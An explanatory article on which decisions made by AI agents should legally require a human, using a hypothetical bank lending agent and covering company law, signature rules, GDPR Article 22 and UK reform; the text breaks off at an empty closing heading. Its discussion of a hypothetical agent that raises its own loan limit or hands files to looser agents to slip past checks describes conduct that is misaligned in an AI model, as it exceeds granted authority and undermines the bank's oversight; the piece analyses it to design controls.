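# Which decisions in AI agent workflows should legally require a natural person

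## What is a decision point in an AI agent's workflow, and what can a law require there?

Many laws require a person to take part in a decision or put their name to it. Company law in many countries allows only human beings to be directors. European data protection law restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone, banking rules often require two people to review the same loan or payment, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign people to oversee them. Most of these rules date from a time when office software could calculate and keep records but could not complete a transaction by itself. AI agents can, and companies now use them to turn down applicants, sign contracts and move money, so each company has to work out which steps still need a person. Legislators have a related problem, because a duty to involve a person takes time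 and adds wage costs wherever it applies, and the person may not catch any mistakes.

### Steps, tool calls and decisions

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Agentic AI*, an overview for the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) compares definitions from several European bodies and finds that all of them include autonomy, reasoning towards a goal, and the ability to interact with an environment. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds the use of tools. Put plainly, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems.

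Today's agents are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. When the task needs a credit report, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a function and includes the applicant's details. The harness runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, an exchange known as a tool call. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the whole cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An agent may repeat this cycle dozens of times for one loan application.

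*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the language model determines an agent's actions, their order and their number while the task is running, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. Later steps also use the output of earlier ones, so if the agent misreads a salary early in the task, it treats the wrong figure as fact from then on. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of an instruction to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy, which can set off calendar look-ups, queries in other systems and outgoing messages without a human decision at any individual step.

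Most steps in an AI agent's workflow are too small for a law to regulate one by one. A decision point is a step at which the agent chooses between courses of action and the choice has consequences. For example, an agent reaches a decision point when it rejects an applicant because of what a bank statement shows, but not when it opens the statement.

Because an agent's path varies, a statute has to tie human approval to an effect, such as a refusal, a signature or a payment, rather than to a numbered step. The company then has to find every place where its agent can produce that effect. The legal blog Inside Privacy, summarising Spanish guidance on agents, describes the same approach to automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to that summary, the assessment depends on the decision's effects and the degree of meaningful human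 intervention, and the use of autonomous technology is not decisive by itself.

### A bank's lending agent

Take a bank that lends to individuals and small companies and gives the work to an agent. The agent has eight decision points:

1. It asks the applicant for documents.
2. It computes a credit score.
3. It refuses a loan.
4. It approves a loan above a set amount, say €100,000.
5. It signs the contract for the bank.
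6. It pays out the money.
7. It terminates a loan in default, so that the whole balance falls due.
8. It widens its own permissions or passes work to another agent.

Banks already let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that First Internet Bank of Indiana cut compliance reviews for government-backed small-business loans from 8–10 hours to under one. Accounting advisers who spoke to Thomson Reuters (2026) described a more limited role for AI. It does the routine work on a loan file, such as refreshing credit scores and updating the value of collateral, while people still estimate how much the bank will lose on bad loans. An agent that refuses, signs and pays on its own goes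 beyond all of these cases, which makes it a useful test.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends starting the analysis of any agent by mapping its operations onto the employees or outside firms that would otherwise carry them out. Before the agent, a clerk at the bank collected the documents, a credit officer decided, a manager signed, the payments desk released the money and a collections team dealt with defaults. At each handover another person saw the file, whether or not a rule required it. Having one agent do all of this removes the handovers and the incidental checks that came with them.

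The eight points differ in what follows from a mistake. The bank can apologize for a needless request for documents and withdraw it, but money sent to a fraudster's account is probably gone. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) sort an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. Sorting actions this way is harder than it looks, because a seemingly minor step can decide the outcome. If the agent keeps asking a self-employed applicant for payslips that do not exist, the application never gets past point 1, and the bank's records never show a refusal. A low score at point 2 may likewise settle the matter before anyone reaches point 3. The lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss warn in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that any single step may look minor while the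 chain as a whole affects a person's credit or job.

Widening permissions (point 8) differs from the other points because it has no immediate effect on any borrower but expands what agents can do later. If an agent raises its own payment limit, or passes a file to a collections agent with looser settings, later actions may escape a check that is still formally in place. The AEPD's suggested controls include human validation of high-risk changes to authentication. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for companies, offers the rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

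### Five things a law can demand

A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company or a public body, that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The bank is a legal person, and it can act only through something else, traditionally its directors and staff. If a statute says that "the lender" must assess the borrower, the bank can comply by having software do the assessment, but not if the statute says that a natural person must do it. The distinction also affects borrowers. Data protection law protects natural persons, so a baker who borrows in her own name may have rights that her limited company lacks.

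A law can require a natural person's involvement in five ways. The loan examples below illustrate these and do not describe any statute in force.

| Requirement | On the lending agent | Who acts, and when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision: a human being must take the decision | A credit officer decides every refusal (point 3) | The officer, before any answer goes out | The application stays open |
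| Prior approval: the agent may propose, a person must agree first | The agent proposes a loan of €200,000 (point 4) | An officer, between the proposal and its effect | The loan waits |
| Supervision: a person watches and can stop or override | The agent pays out while an employee monitors the payments (point 6) | The employee, at any time while the agent runs | The money leaves |
| Review on request: the affected person can have a human being reconsider | A refused applicant asks for a second look (point 3) | The applicant, then a reviewer, after the refusal | The refusal stands |
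| Certification: a person signs that something is true or was checked, and is liable if it is false | A manager certifies that the bank verified the borrower's income before signing (point 5) | The manager, at the signing or on a reporting date | The contract stops, or the bank is in breach while the loan runs on, depending on the statute |

Drafters should probably read the last column first. If an officer is inattentive, prior approval holds the agent up until the officer responds, whereas supervision lets the agent carry on and any mistakes take effect. Instant payments clear in seconds, so supervising payouts achieves little unless the bank builds in a pause. Review on request depends on the applicant knowing that the right exists and thinking it worth using. It also cannot help with a wrongly *approved* loan, because a borrower who got the money has no reason to ask for a review.

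A reserved decision and a prior approval can be nearly identical in the software a person uses, even if they look very different in a statute. In Huang and Zhou's lending case, an agent assesses loans to small businesses but may only recommend, and a human credit officer makes the final decision. They implement this with what they call an approval gate, which in its general form blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The officer makes the decision if they open the file and reach a view before reading the recommendation, but only gives prior approval if they read "refuse" and click to confirm. The bank's log may not show which happened.

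Companies that design agents use a similar but shorter set of options. The January version of Singapore's IMDA framework, which was updated in May 2026 according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), set out four levels of human involvement. They range from a person directing and approving every step to a person only observing, with possible audits afterwards. In between, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. The levels don't include review on request or certification, which is unsurprising because both depend on relationships outside the software. Review on request depends on the borrower's right against the bank, and certification depends on the manager's personal liability.

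Engineers can also replace human approval with safeguards that don't require a person at the moment of action. On the scale of permitted autonomy in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent at the middle level may act only if a human approves the action, the action is reversible, or some mitigation is in place. If an agent requests documents, being able to withdraw the request may be as good a safeguard as approval. If it terminates a loan and the borrower sells the van to pay it off, it is less clear what reversing the termination would mean.

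### Rubber-stamp approval and real control

All five requirements can leave a record that a person was present, but that record is not evidence that the person made any difference. An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have given it whatever the proposal contained. A reviewer has real control when they can detect a bad proposal, have the power to stop it, and do so often enough to change outcomes.

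The catch rate turns this into something a bank can measure. It is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that a reviewer stops:

catch rate = bad proposals stopped ÷ all bad proposals made

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 large loans in a year, and the bank should not make 40 of them. An officer who approves everything stops none of the 40, so the officer's catch rate is zero despite having signed off on all 1,000 loans. A colleague who stops 30 of the 40 has a catch rate of 75 per cent.

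The share of bad proposals that an officer stops should be reported with the share of sound proposals the officer also stops, because an officer who rejects every loan scores 100 per cent on the first measure. An officer who exercises real control stops a larger share of the bad proposals than of the sound ones. Someone who rejects one loan in ten at random will stop about 4 of the 40 bad ones and 96 of the 960 good ones, which is 10 per cent of each, so the rejections don't help the bank tell bad loans from good ones.

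The count of bad proposals should also include those that no one reviews. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for measuring how far AI developers have passed the review of AI work to AI, argues for "end-to-end detection efficacy", which is how reliably people catch problems once the measure includes gaps in automated monitoring, failures of that monitoring and failures of the human reviewers. If another 40 of the bank's bad loans fall below the €100,000 threshold and no one reviews them, the careful officer still stops 30, but the rate for the whole system is 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent.

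The figures are hard to get. A bank learns about a bad approval when the borrower stops paying, perhaps two years later. It may never learn about a bad refusal, since nobody finds out whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. An unbroken run of approvals is also weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive officer who saw only sound proposals would approve them all too. The practical solution is to add files with known faults to the queue and count how many the officer sends back. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight works, and planting such files would be one form of audit.

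Failures of control have different causes, and a low catch rate does not show which one is responsible. Artzt and deVadoss hold that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before harm occurs. The AEPD's longer list adds training, independence from pressure and diligence, including resistance to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. A payments clerk who sees an amount and an account number, but not the loan file, cannot spot a forged payslip, however carefully the clerk looks. An officer with 400 approvals to process in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that even people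 with time and a full list of the agent's steps can miss small but consequential errors.

The direct effect of a duty on errors at any one point is roughly the number of bad proposals there, multiplied by the share caught by the people it brings in, minus those the bank would have stopped anyway. This effect will vary across the eight points. Requests for documents are frequent and mostly harmless, while terminations are rare and can ruin someone. At the payout, a person may have full power to stop the money but no way to tell that it should be stopped. There can be other reasons to require a person, such as having someone who must answer for a refusal, but a legislator who relies on them should also know how the duty affects errors. At which of the eight points does a legal duty to involve a person change what happens to the borrower and the bank, rather than only add a signature?

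## When does company law require a human being to decide or sign?

Company law rarely requires a human being to take a particular step in a transaction. By default, a contract can bind a company even if nobody there has read it. The exceptions concern who may hold certain posts and who may sign certain documents.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In the United States, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress set this rule in 2000 in the E-SIGN Act, which is the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter. The Code defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual at that moment. Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough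 to cover modern AI agents.

The word "solely" leaves every other objection to a contract in place, such as fraud or a missing formality. The attribution condition matters more for AI, because E-SIGN contains no test of when a program's action counts as the company's. State law supplies one through the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to the person whose act produced it. The drafters' comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent, which they treat as a tool, and give the example of a computer that issues purchase orders in response to inventory data. Under section 14, as enacted in the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* section, two electronic agents can form a contract "even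 if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

These rules fit a program that follows fixed instructions. The drafters noted in 1999 that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left it to the courts to adapt. In Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the best-known case so far, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, but the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. Because the programs were deterministic, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software and found that the programmer had not known of a mistake. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody wrote its responses in advance.

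The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no natural person reviewed the actions that formed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

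Suppose the bank's agent offers a loan at 0.4 per cent interest instead of 4 per cent. Article 7 attributes the offer to the bank. The optional Article 8 would prevent the borrower from relying on the offer if the bank could not reasonably have expected it and the borrower knew, or should have known, that the bank did not expect it. A borrower who received an offer of 3.6 per cent would probably keep the loan.

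A model law has no legal force until a state enacts it. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help its members adopt this UNCITRAL text and other recent ones, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. A state that adopts the UNCITRAL text can still require human involvement through other statutes, because Article 2 preserves them.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* encourages one human check, by the customer. Under section 10, if an individual makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as typing an extra zero in a loan amount, and the agent gave no opportunity to correct it, the individual can avoid the effect of the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return the money and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this rule by contract, but a lender can avoid it by adding a confirmation screen.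 Errors by the agent itself fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

### Who may be a director or officer

Software cannot sit on a company's board, although it can make the company's contracts. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest US companies, requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person" (section 141(b)). Members of the board's committees must also be natural persons, because only directors can join them. Under section 76(3) of the German Stock Corporation Act, only natural persons with full legal capacity can serve on the management board.

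British law is less strict. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires "at least one director who is a natural person", so other companies can also be directors. Software cannot be a director because it is neither a human being nor a legal person. A British company that serves as a director also needs a human director of its own.

The rules for officers, who run the business from day to day, vary more. Section 142 of Delaware's statute lets the bylaws or the board define the posts and does not require officers to be natural persons. An article in the National Law Review contrasts Nevada, where every officer must be a natural person, with California, where the statute does not expressly require this and a "President AI" may be possible. The lack of a requirement in Delaware probably should not be read as permission to appoint an AI officer, because officers owe duties to the company and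 software has no legal capacity to owe them.

Some state legislators want an explicit ban. As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a legal entity and would make any such appointment void. Fox News reports similar proposals elsewhere in the country. The Ohio Legislature lists a third House committee hearing for the bill on 13 November 2025. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless it becomes law.

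In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the industry group TechNet objects that the bill's definition of AI could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill's liability rules because they would stop a company from blaming its AI agent for harm. The bill's ban on appointing AI to posts would change little for a bank, since a lending agent can approve every loan without holding one. A separate duty of supervision could affect the bank more, because owners would have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over AI that could affect people's welfare or property.

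### Signatures and seals

In England and Wales, most contracts need no special form, and under section 43 of the Companies Act a person acting with the company's authority can make them. Section 44 sets out how a company formally executes a document, which matters mainly for deeds, such as a deed releasing a mortgage. Unless the company uses its common seal, two authorised signatories (directors or the company secretary) must sign, or one director must sign in front of a witness.

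In Germany, section 78 of the Stock Corporation Act requires all members of a stock corporation's management board to act together when representing the company, unless the articles provide otherwise. Articles commonly allow two members to sign together, or one member to sign with a *Prokurist*, an employee who holds a broad, registered power to represent the company. In Switzerland, each director can represent the company alone by default under Article 718 of the Code of Obligations. Many Swiss companies instead register joint signature by two, in which case one signatory generally cannot bind the company alone.

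Companies authorize employees to sign routine contracts, so board members do not sign every loan. A version of Section 492 of Germany's Civil Code that predates today's AI agents even excused the lender from signing a consumer loan contract if an automatic device had produced the lender's declaration.

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which covers electronic identification and trust services, defines a signatory as a natural person who creates an electronic signature. A company creates an electronic seal instead. A signature expresses a person's assent to a document, while a seal is evidence that the document came from the company and has not been altered since. A qualified electronic signature, the strictest grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, whereas a qualified seal creates only a presumption of origin and integrity. The lending agent could therefore seal 10,000 account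 statements overnight with nobody present, but a person would have to sign any document for which national law requires a handwritten signature or its electronic equivalent.

eIDAS also requires that signatories be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep the data used to create the signature under their sole control. A manager who gives an agent a personal signing key so that it can sign in the manager's name puts that control in doubt. Some signing products also let a manager unlock the key once and sign a batch of, say, 200 contracts, and eIDAS does not require the manager to read any of them.

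### What a signature proves

Signature rules establish that someone had authority to commit the company and that the document is the company's act, but not that anyone read it. English courts have long held people to documents they signed unread, most famously in *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). In the United States, the comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* treat a click on "I agree" as a signature because the person intends a legally significant act.

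Section 44 of the Companies Act goes further in protecting outsiders. A purchaser who pays in good faith can treat a document as properly executed if it merely purports to carry the right signatures. This makes sense because a borrower or buyer cannot see how a bank reached its decision, and having to find out would slow trade. Requiring two signatures still makes it harder for a dishonest employee to commit the company alone, though an inattentive colleague may sign anyway.

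The rules also give an injured party someone to sue, but on an ordinary loan contract the defendant is the bank, not the director who signed. According to Baker McKenzie, a recent California statute prevents a company that used AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Rules requiring directors to be natural persons add individuals who owe duties to the company and whom a court can disqualify or order to pay damages. Certification rules, such as those in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, add personal liability for the signer.

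### How far a board can delegate to software

A board of natural persons can leave most work to others. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's statute, a company is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so a bank's directors do not have to approve loans themselves. The main limit on this delegation is their duty to supervise. Under Delaware case law since *Caremark* (1996), directors breach that duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system of reporting and controls, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, so they rarely win. A bank's board would risk liability if it let an AI agent approve loans and never received figures on the agent's errors, or if it read in every quarterly report that the agent was paying out to forged identities and left it running.

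English law reached a similar position after the 1995 collapse of Barings bank, where a trader, Nick Leeson, had hidden enormous losses. In *Re Barings (No 5)*, the High Court disqualified three of the group's former directors. The judge held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise the work. A board can trust a credit officer partly because of the officer's record and fear of dismissal, but its trust in an AI lending agent has to rest on testing and monitoring. The board therefore arguably needs to know more about the agent than about any one of its credit officers.

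Directors also need to know whether they can rely on reports that an AI system writes. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects them when they rely on any other person whom they reasonably believe to be an expert and whom the company selected with reasonable care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines whether that protection extends to AI. A report that goes straight from an AI system to the board does not fit this wording well, because the system is not an officer, an employee or any other "person". An article on JD Supra raises the same question about California, where the statute covers only the human sources it lists.

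If the chief risk officer presents the AI's findings, the directors can argue that they relied on the officer. This gives a board a legal incentive to receive AI findings through a person, but the wording does not require the officer to have checked them.

Some scholars would change the rule for directors. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, argues that AI directors can offer benefits that human directors cannot and that the usual justifications for requiring natural persons fail. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could make AI a legal person, as it did with companies, once AI acquires self-awareness and agency. But Rhee thinks AI managers would be desirable only if they created more value than AI used as a tool.

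In a 2020 article, Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche criticised what they called the "tech nirvana fallacy", the habit of comparing flawless machines with fallible people. They pointed out that someone still chooses and controls the software, and that this person's interests may conflict with the company's. In *Governance of Corporate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Strine (2025) works from the law's general approach to corporate responsibility and does not propose rules for particular uses of AI.

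The case for AI directors is weakest on sanctions, because damages or a ban on serving as a director would not deter a system with no money or career of its own. A stronger argument is that an AI could read every loan file at a bank, which a human board cannot do. But the bank can get that benefit by using AI to advise its human directors, so it does not justify giving the AI a vote.

### Approving, signing and widening permissions

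Company law does not by itself require a person to approve a €200,000 loan (point 4). The board can set, raise or abolish the €100,000 threshold, as long as it supervises the results. People must decide if the company's articles or a board resolution reserve large loans to the board or one of its committees. In Delaware, section 143 also allows a company to lend to its own staff when, "in the judgment of the directors", the loan may reasonably be expected to benefit the company. Directors could probably satisfy this with a standing policy on staff loans, but an agent that treated an employee like any other applicant might miss the condition. Banking law adds other requirements, including rules on having two directors.

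Who must sign (point 5) depends on the document. Under US or English law, the agent alone can usually conclude an ordinary loan agreement for the bank. An English bank that releases a mortgage by deed needs the signatures that section 44 prescribes, unless it uses its common seal. A bank in Germany or Switzerland may need two people for a contract that only its registered representatives can sign. By then the agent may have settled the amount and interest rate, and signatories who see only the contract are unlikely to notice an error.

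Widening permissions (point 8) is the most difficult case because it changes authority inside the bank before any contract exists. Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the company grants, from apparent authority, which arises when the company's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe it has granted authority. Suppose the agent may approve loans up to €100,000 and raises its limit to €500,000 without authorisation from anyone at the bank. A borrower who receives a €400,000 offer through the bank's website has little reason to doubt it, and the offer may well bind the bank. Under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL text, the bank could not disown the offer merely because it was unexpected. A change to one software setting can therefore increase the bank's obligations without a decision by anyone the board appointed.

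A related problem arises when agents instruct other agents. Artzt and deVadoss warn that authority then becomes fragmented, and they want organisations to define its scope in advance. US courts have only begun to consider how far an agent's permission extends. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent. A district court rejected the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's authorisation to access a platform, but the court's injunction is on hold pending an appeal. The dispute concerned access to someone else's website, but a bank should be similarly cautious about assuming that permission for one agent covers the agents it instructs.

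None of these company-law rules expressly requires a person to approve a change in an agent's permissions. But the duty to supervise gives a board good reason to require approval from named people, because each change delegates authority. These changes should also be much rarer than loan approvals, so a reviewer could spend an hour on each one at little cost to the bank.

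## When does data protection law require a human decision?

Company law leaves a bank largely free to let an agent refuse borrowers and call in their loans. Data protection law is stricter because its rules depend on how a decision affects the borrower. Its main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The rule has roots in a French law of 1978, and the EU first adopted a version of it in 1995. A company that breaches Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

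### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three conditions are met, as Nathan Genicot explains in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023): there is a decision about an individual, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on that person or affects them to a similarly significant degree. The baker who borrows through her limited company falls outside Article 22, except perhaps where she guarantees the loan herself and the agent assesses her too.

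A lender's decisions usually have effects that are clearly significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and WP251, the main set of guidelines on Article 22, adds the cancellation of a contract. The EU's national data protection authorities jointly adopted WP251 in 2017 and revised it in 2018.

A bank breaks the rule by taking the decision, even if the borrower never objects. The authorities in WP251 and the EU's Court of Justice in 2023 both rejected the reading that the "right not to be subject" applies only once the borrower has objected.

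The exceptions allow a company to take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

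Unless the bank has an exception, a person must take a real part in the decision before the applicant gets an answer. If it has one, the agent can decide alone, and the applicant gets human review on request.

The contract exception therefore depends largely on what "necessary" means. According to WP251, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Credit officers decided loan applications for generations, so on a strict reading a bank could hardly ever use this exception. But WP251 also states that routine human involvement can be impractical at very high volumes, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a job. An online consumer lender therefore has a better case for using the exception than a bank that handles 30 business loans a week. Consent is also difficult to rely on, because it must be freely given, and an applicant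 who cannot get a loan any other way has little choice.

A bank that uses an exception must also give the borrower meaningful information about the logic of the decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a formula is not enough. A language model can write a fluent reason for any refusal, but that reason may not match what produced the refusal, so an agent's own account is doubtful evidence of the principles applied. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining its automated refusals of credit card applications.

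### Why a company might add a nominal reviewer

If "solely" is read literally, a company can avoid all of these duties by adding a person to the process. If a bank clerk clicks to confirm each refusal, the decision is no longer based only on automated processing. The bank then needs no exception, and the applicant loses the rights to human review and to an explanation of the logic.

Suppose the agent recommends 20,000 refusals a year, and 2 per cent of refused applicants would ask for a review if they could. These invented figures illustrate how the costs compare.

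| Arrangement | Staff time per year | Position on a literal reading of "solely" |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk confirms every refusal, at 30 seconds each | 167 hours | Article 22 does not apply |
| The agent refuses alone, and an officer spends an hour on each of the 400 reviews | 400 hours | The bank needs an exception and must offer review and explanations |
| An officer studies every file for 30 minutes | 10,000 hours | Article 22 does not apply |

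The clerk costs the least and would probably catch very few errors. But under the literal reading, the clerk is in the same legal position as the officer who spends half an hour on each file.

WP251, the data protection authorities' guidelines, says that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under the guidelines, the company should also use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing to record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

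Guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar line in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud, and it argued that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges did not, because Uber had failed to explain the reviewers' qualifications or show that they had any real influence on the outcome. They concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied Article 22 to automated deductions from drivers' earnings. (The EU's newer Platform Work Directive regulates such decisions directly.)

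Uber immediately had to explain its decisions, but it did not have to reinstate anyone. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply. For a bank, the more useful lesson is that a procedure that mentions human review will not persuade a court unless the bank can show who the reviewers were, what they saw and what they could change.

A bank may pass this test and still lack real control, because an officer with full authority and the complete file can confirm everything out of habit. WP251 covers a reviewer's powers and working methods, but neither it nor the Amsterdam court sets a minimum rate for catching errors. The officer's catch rate on files with planted errors would be much stronger evidence of control than a job description.

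### When a score is already the decision

A bank can also put a capable person at the wrong step in a lending process. The Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), its first interpretation of Article 22. SCHUFA, a German company, computes credit scores but does not lend. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and requested the deletion of incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a business secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She challenged that decision in the Wiesbaden Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

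On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that it was, provided that the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The Court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges interpreted "decision" broadly, and they were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the borrower an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, because it had refused nothing. The bank would have to give one but could not, because it had not computed the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on the company that knows how it was calculated. SCHUFA could still rely on an exception, such as a German law authorising credit scoring, if that law met the GDPR's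 conditions.

Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score may be a decision when one bank treats it as conclusive and not when another weighs it against other factors. This creates a practical difficulty for SCHUFA, which has to inform people before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how each customer will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and notes that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them, whatever their later use.

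The ruling also affects an agent whose output a person confirms. Suppose a credit officer accepts 99 of every 100 refusals that an agent recommends. A borrower can argue that the bank draws strongly on the recommendations and that the agent has therefore taken the decision. The bank can reply that the judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another. Here the bank holds both the recommendation and the file, so the borrower has only one company to deal with. But the Court also wanted to prevent companies from circumventing Article 22, and an employee who approves recommendations without examining them raises the same concern. Courts will probably not count routine confirmation as a human decision, although the Court of Justice has not yet decided the point.

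It is less clear how to treat an officer who works carefully and still nearly always agrees with the agent. Suppose two officers each confirm 97 per cent of the agent's refusals. One spends 20 minutes telephoning applicants and checking their documents, while the other spends 20 seconds on the summary. WP251 distinguishes between them because only the first considers the relevant data. A test based on how often a low score leads to a refusal cannot distinguish between them. The better reading is probably that the bank should explain a high rate of agreement, which it can do by showing how the officer works and what happens to faulty recommendations.

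### The United Kingdom's different approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed it. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D.

Article 22A puts the substance of the WP251 test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as creditworthiness. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

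The general prohibition no longer applies, so under Article 22C a company may let a machine take significant decisions alone if it has safeguards in place. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A UK bank with another lawful basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. For most loans, UK law now in effect requires human review only when the applicant requests it.

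This reduces the benefit of a nominal reviewer. In the example with 20,000 refusals, a UK bank that lets its agent refuse alone spends 400 hours on reviews. Employing a clerk to approve each refusal with a click would save at most 233 of those hours and would probably fail the statutory test.

But review on request catches few errors. If 5 per cent of the 20,000 refusals are wrong, that is 1,000 errors. If those applicants ask for a review as rarely as everyone else, only 20 of the errors reach an officer, so even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would catch only 2 per cent of them. People with a good case may ask for a review more often, which would raise the figure, but only if they can tell that something went wrong.

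Article 22B still prohibits solely automated decisions based entirely or partly on sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or the company meets narrow conditions tied to substantial public interest. This could matter more for agents than for older scoring systems. A scorecard uses a fixed list of inputs, so a bank can leave out health. An agent that reads six months of bank statements will come across payments to clinics, churches and trade unions, and the bank may struggle to show that none of them influenced the result. Removing these entries before the agent sees the statements would be more reliable than instructing it to ignore them.

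The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has long applied a standard close to that of WP251. Under its AI guidance, reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as other factors. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO stressed that organisations remain responsible for their agents' compliance with data protection law, and it expected agents to increase automated decision-making. The report explores future developments and is not formal guidance, so it does not settle how much a person must do at each step of an agent's work.

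### Where EU reform stands

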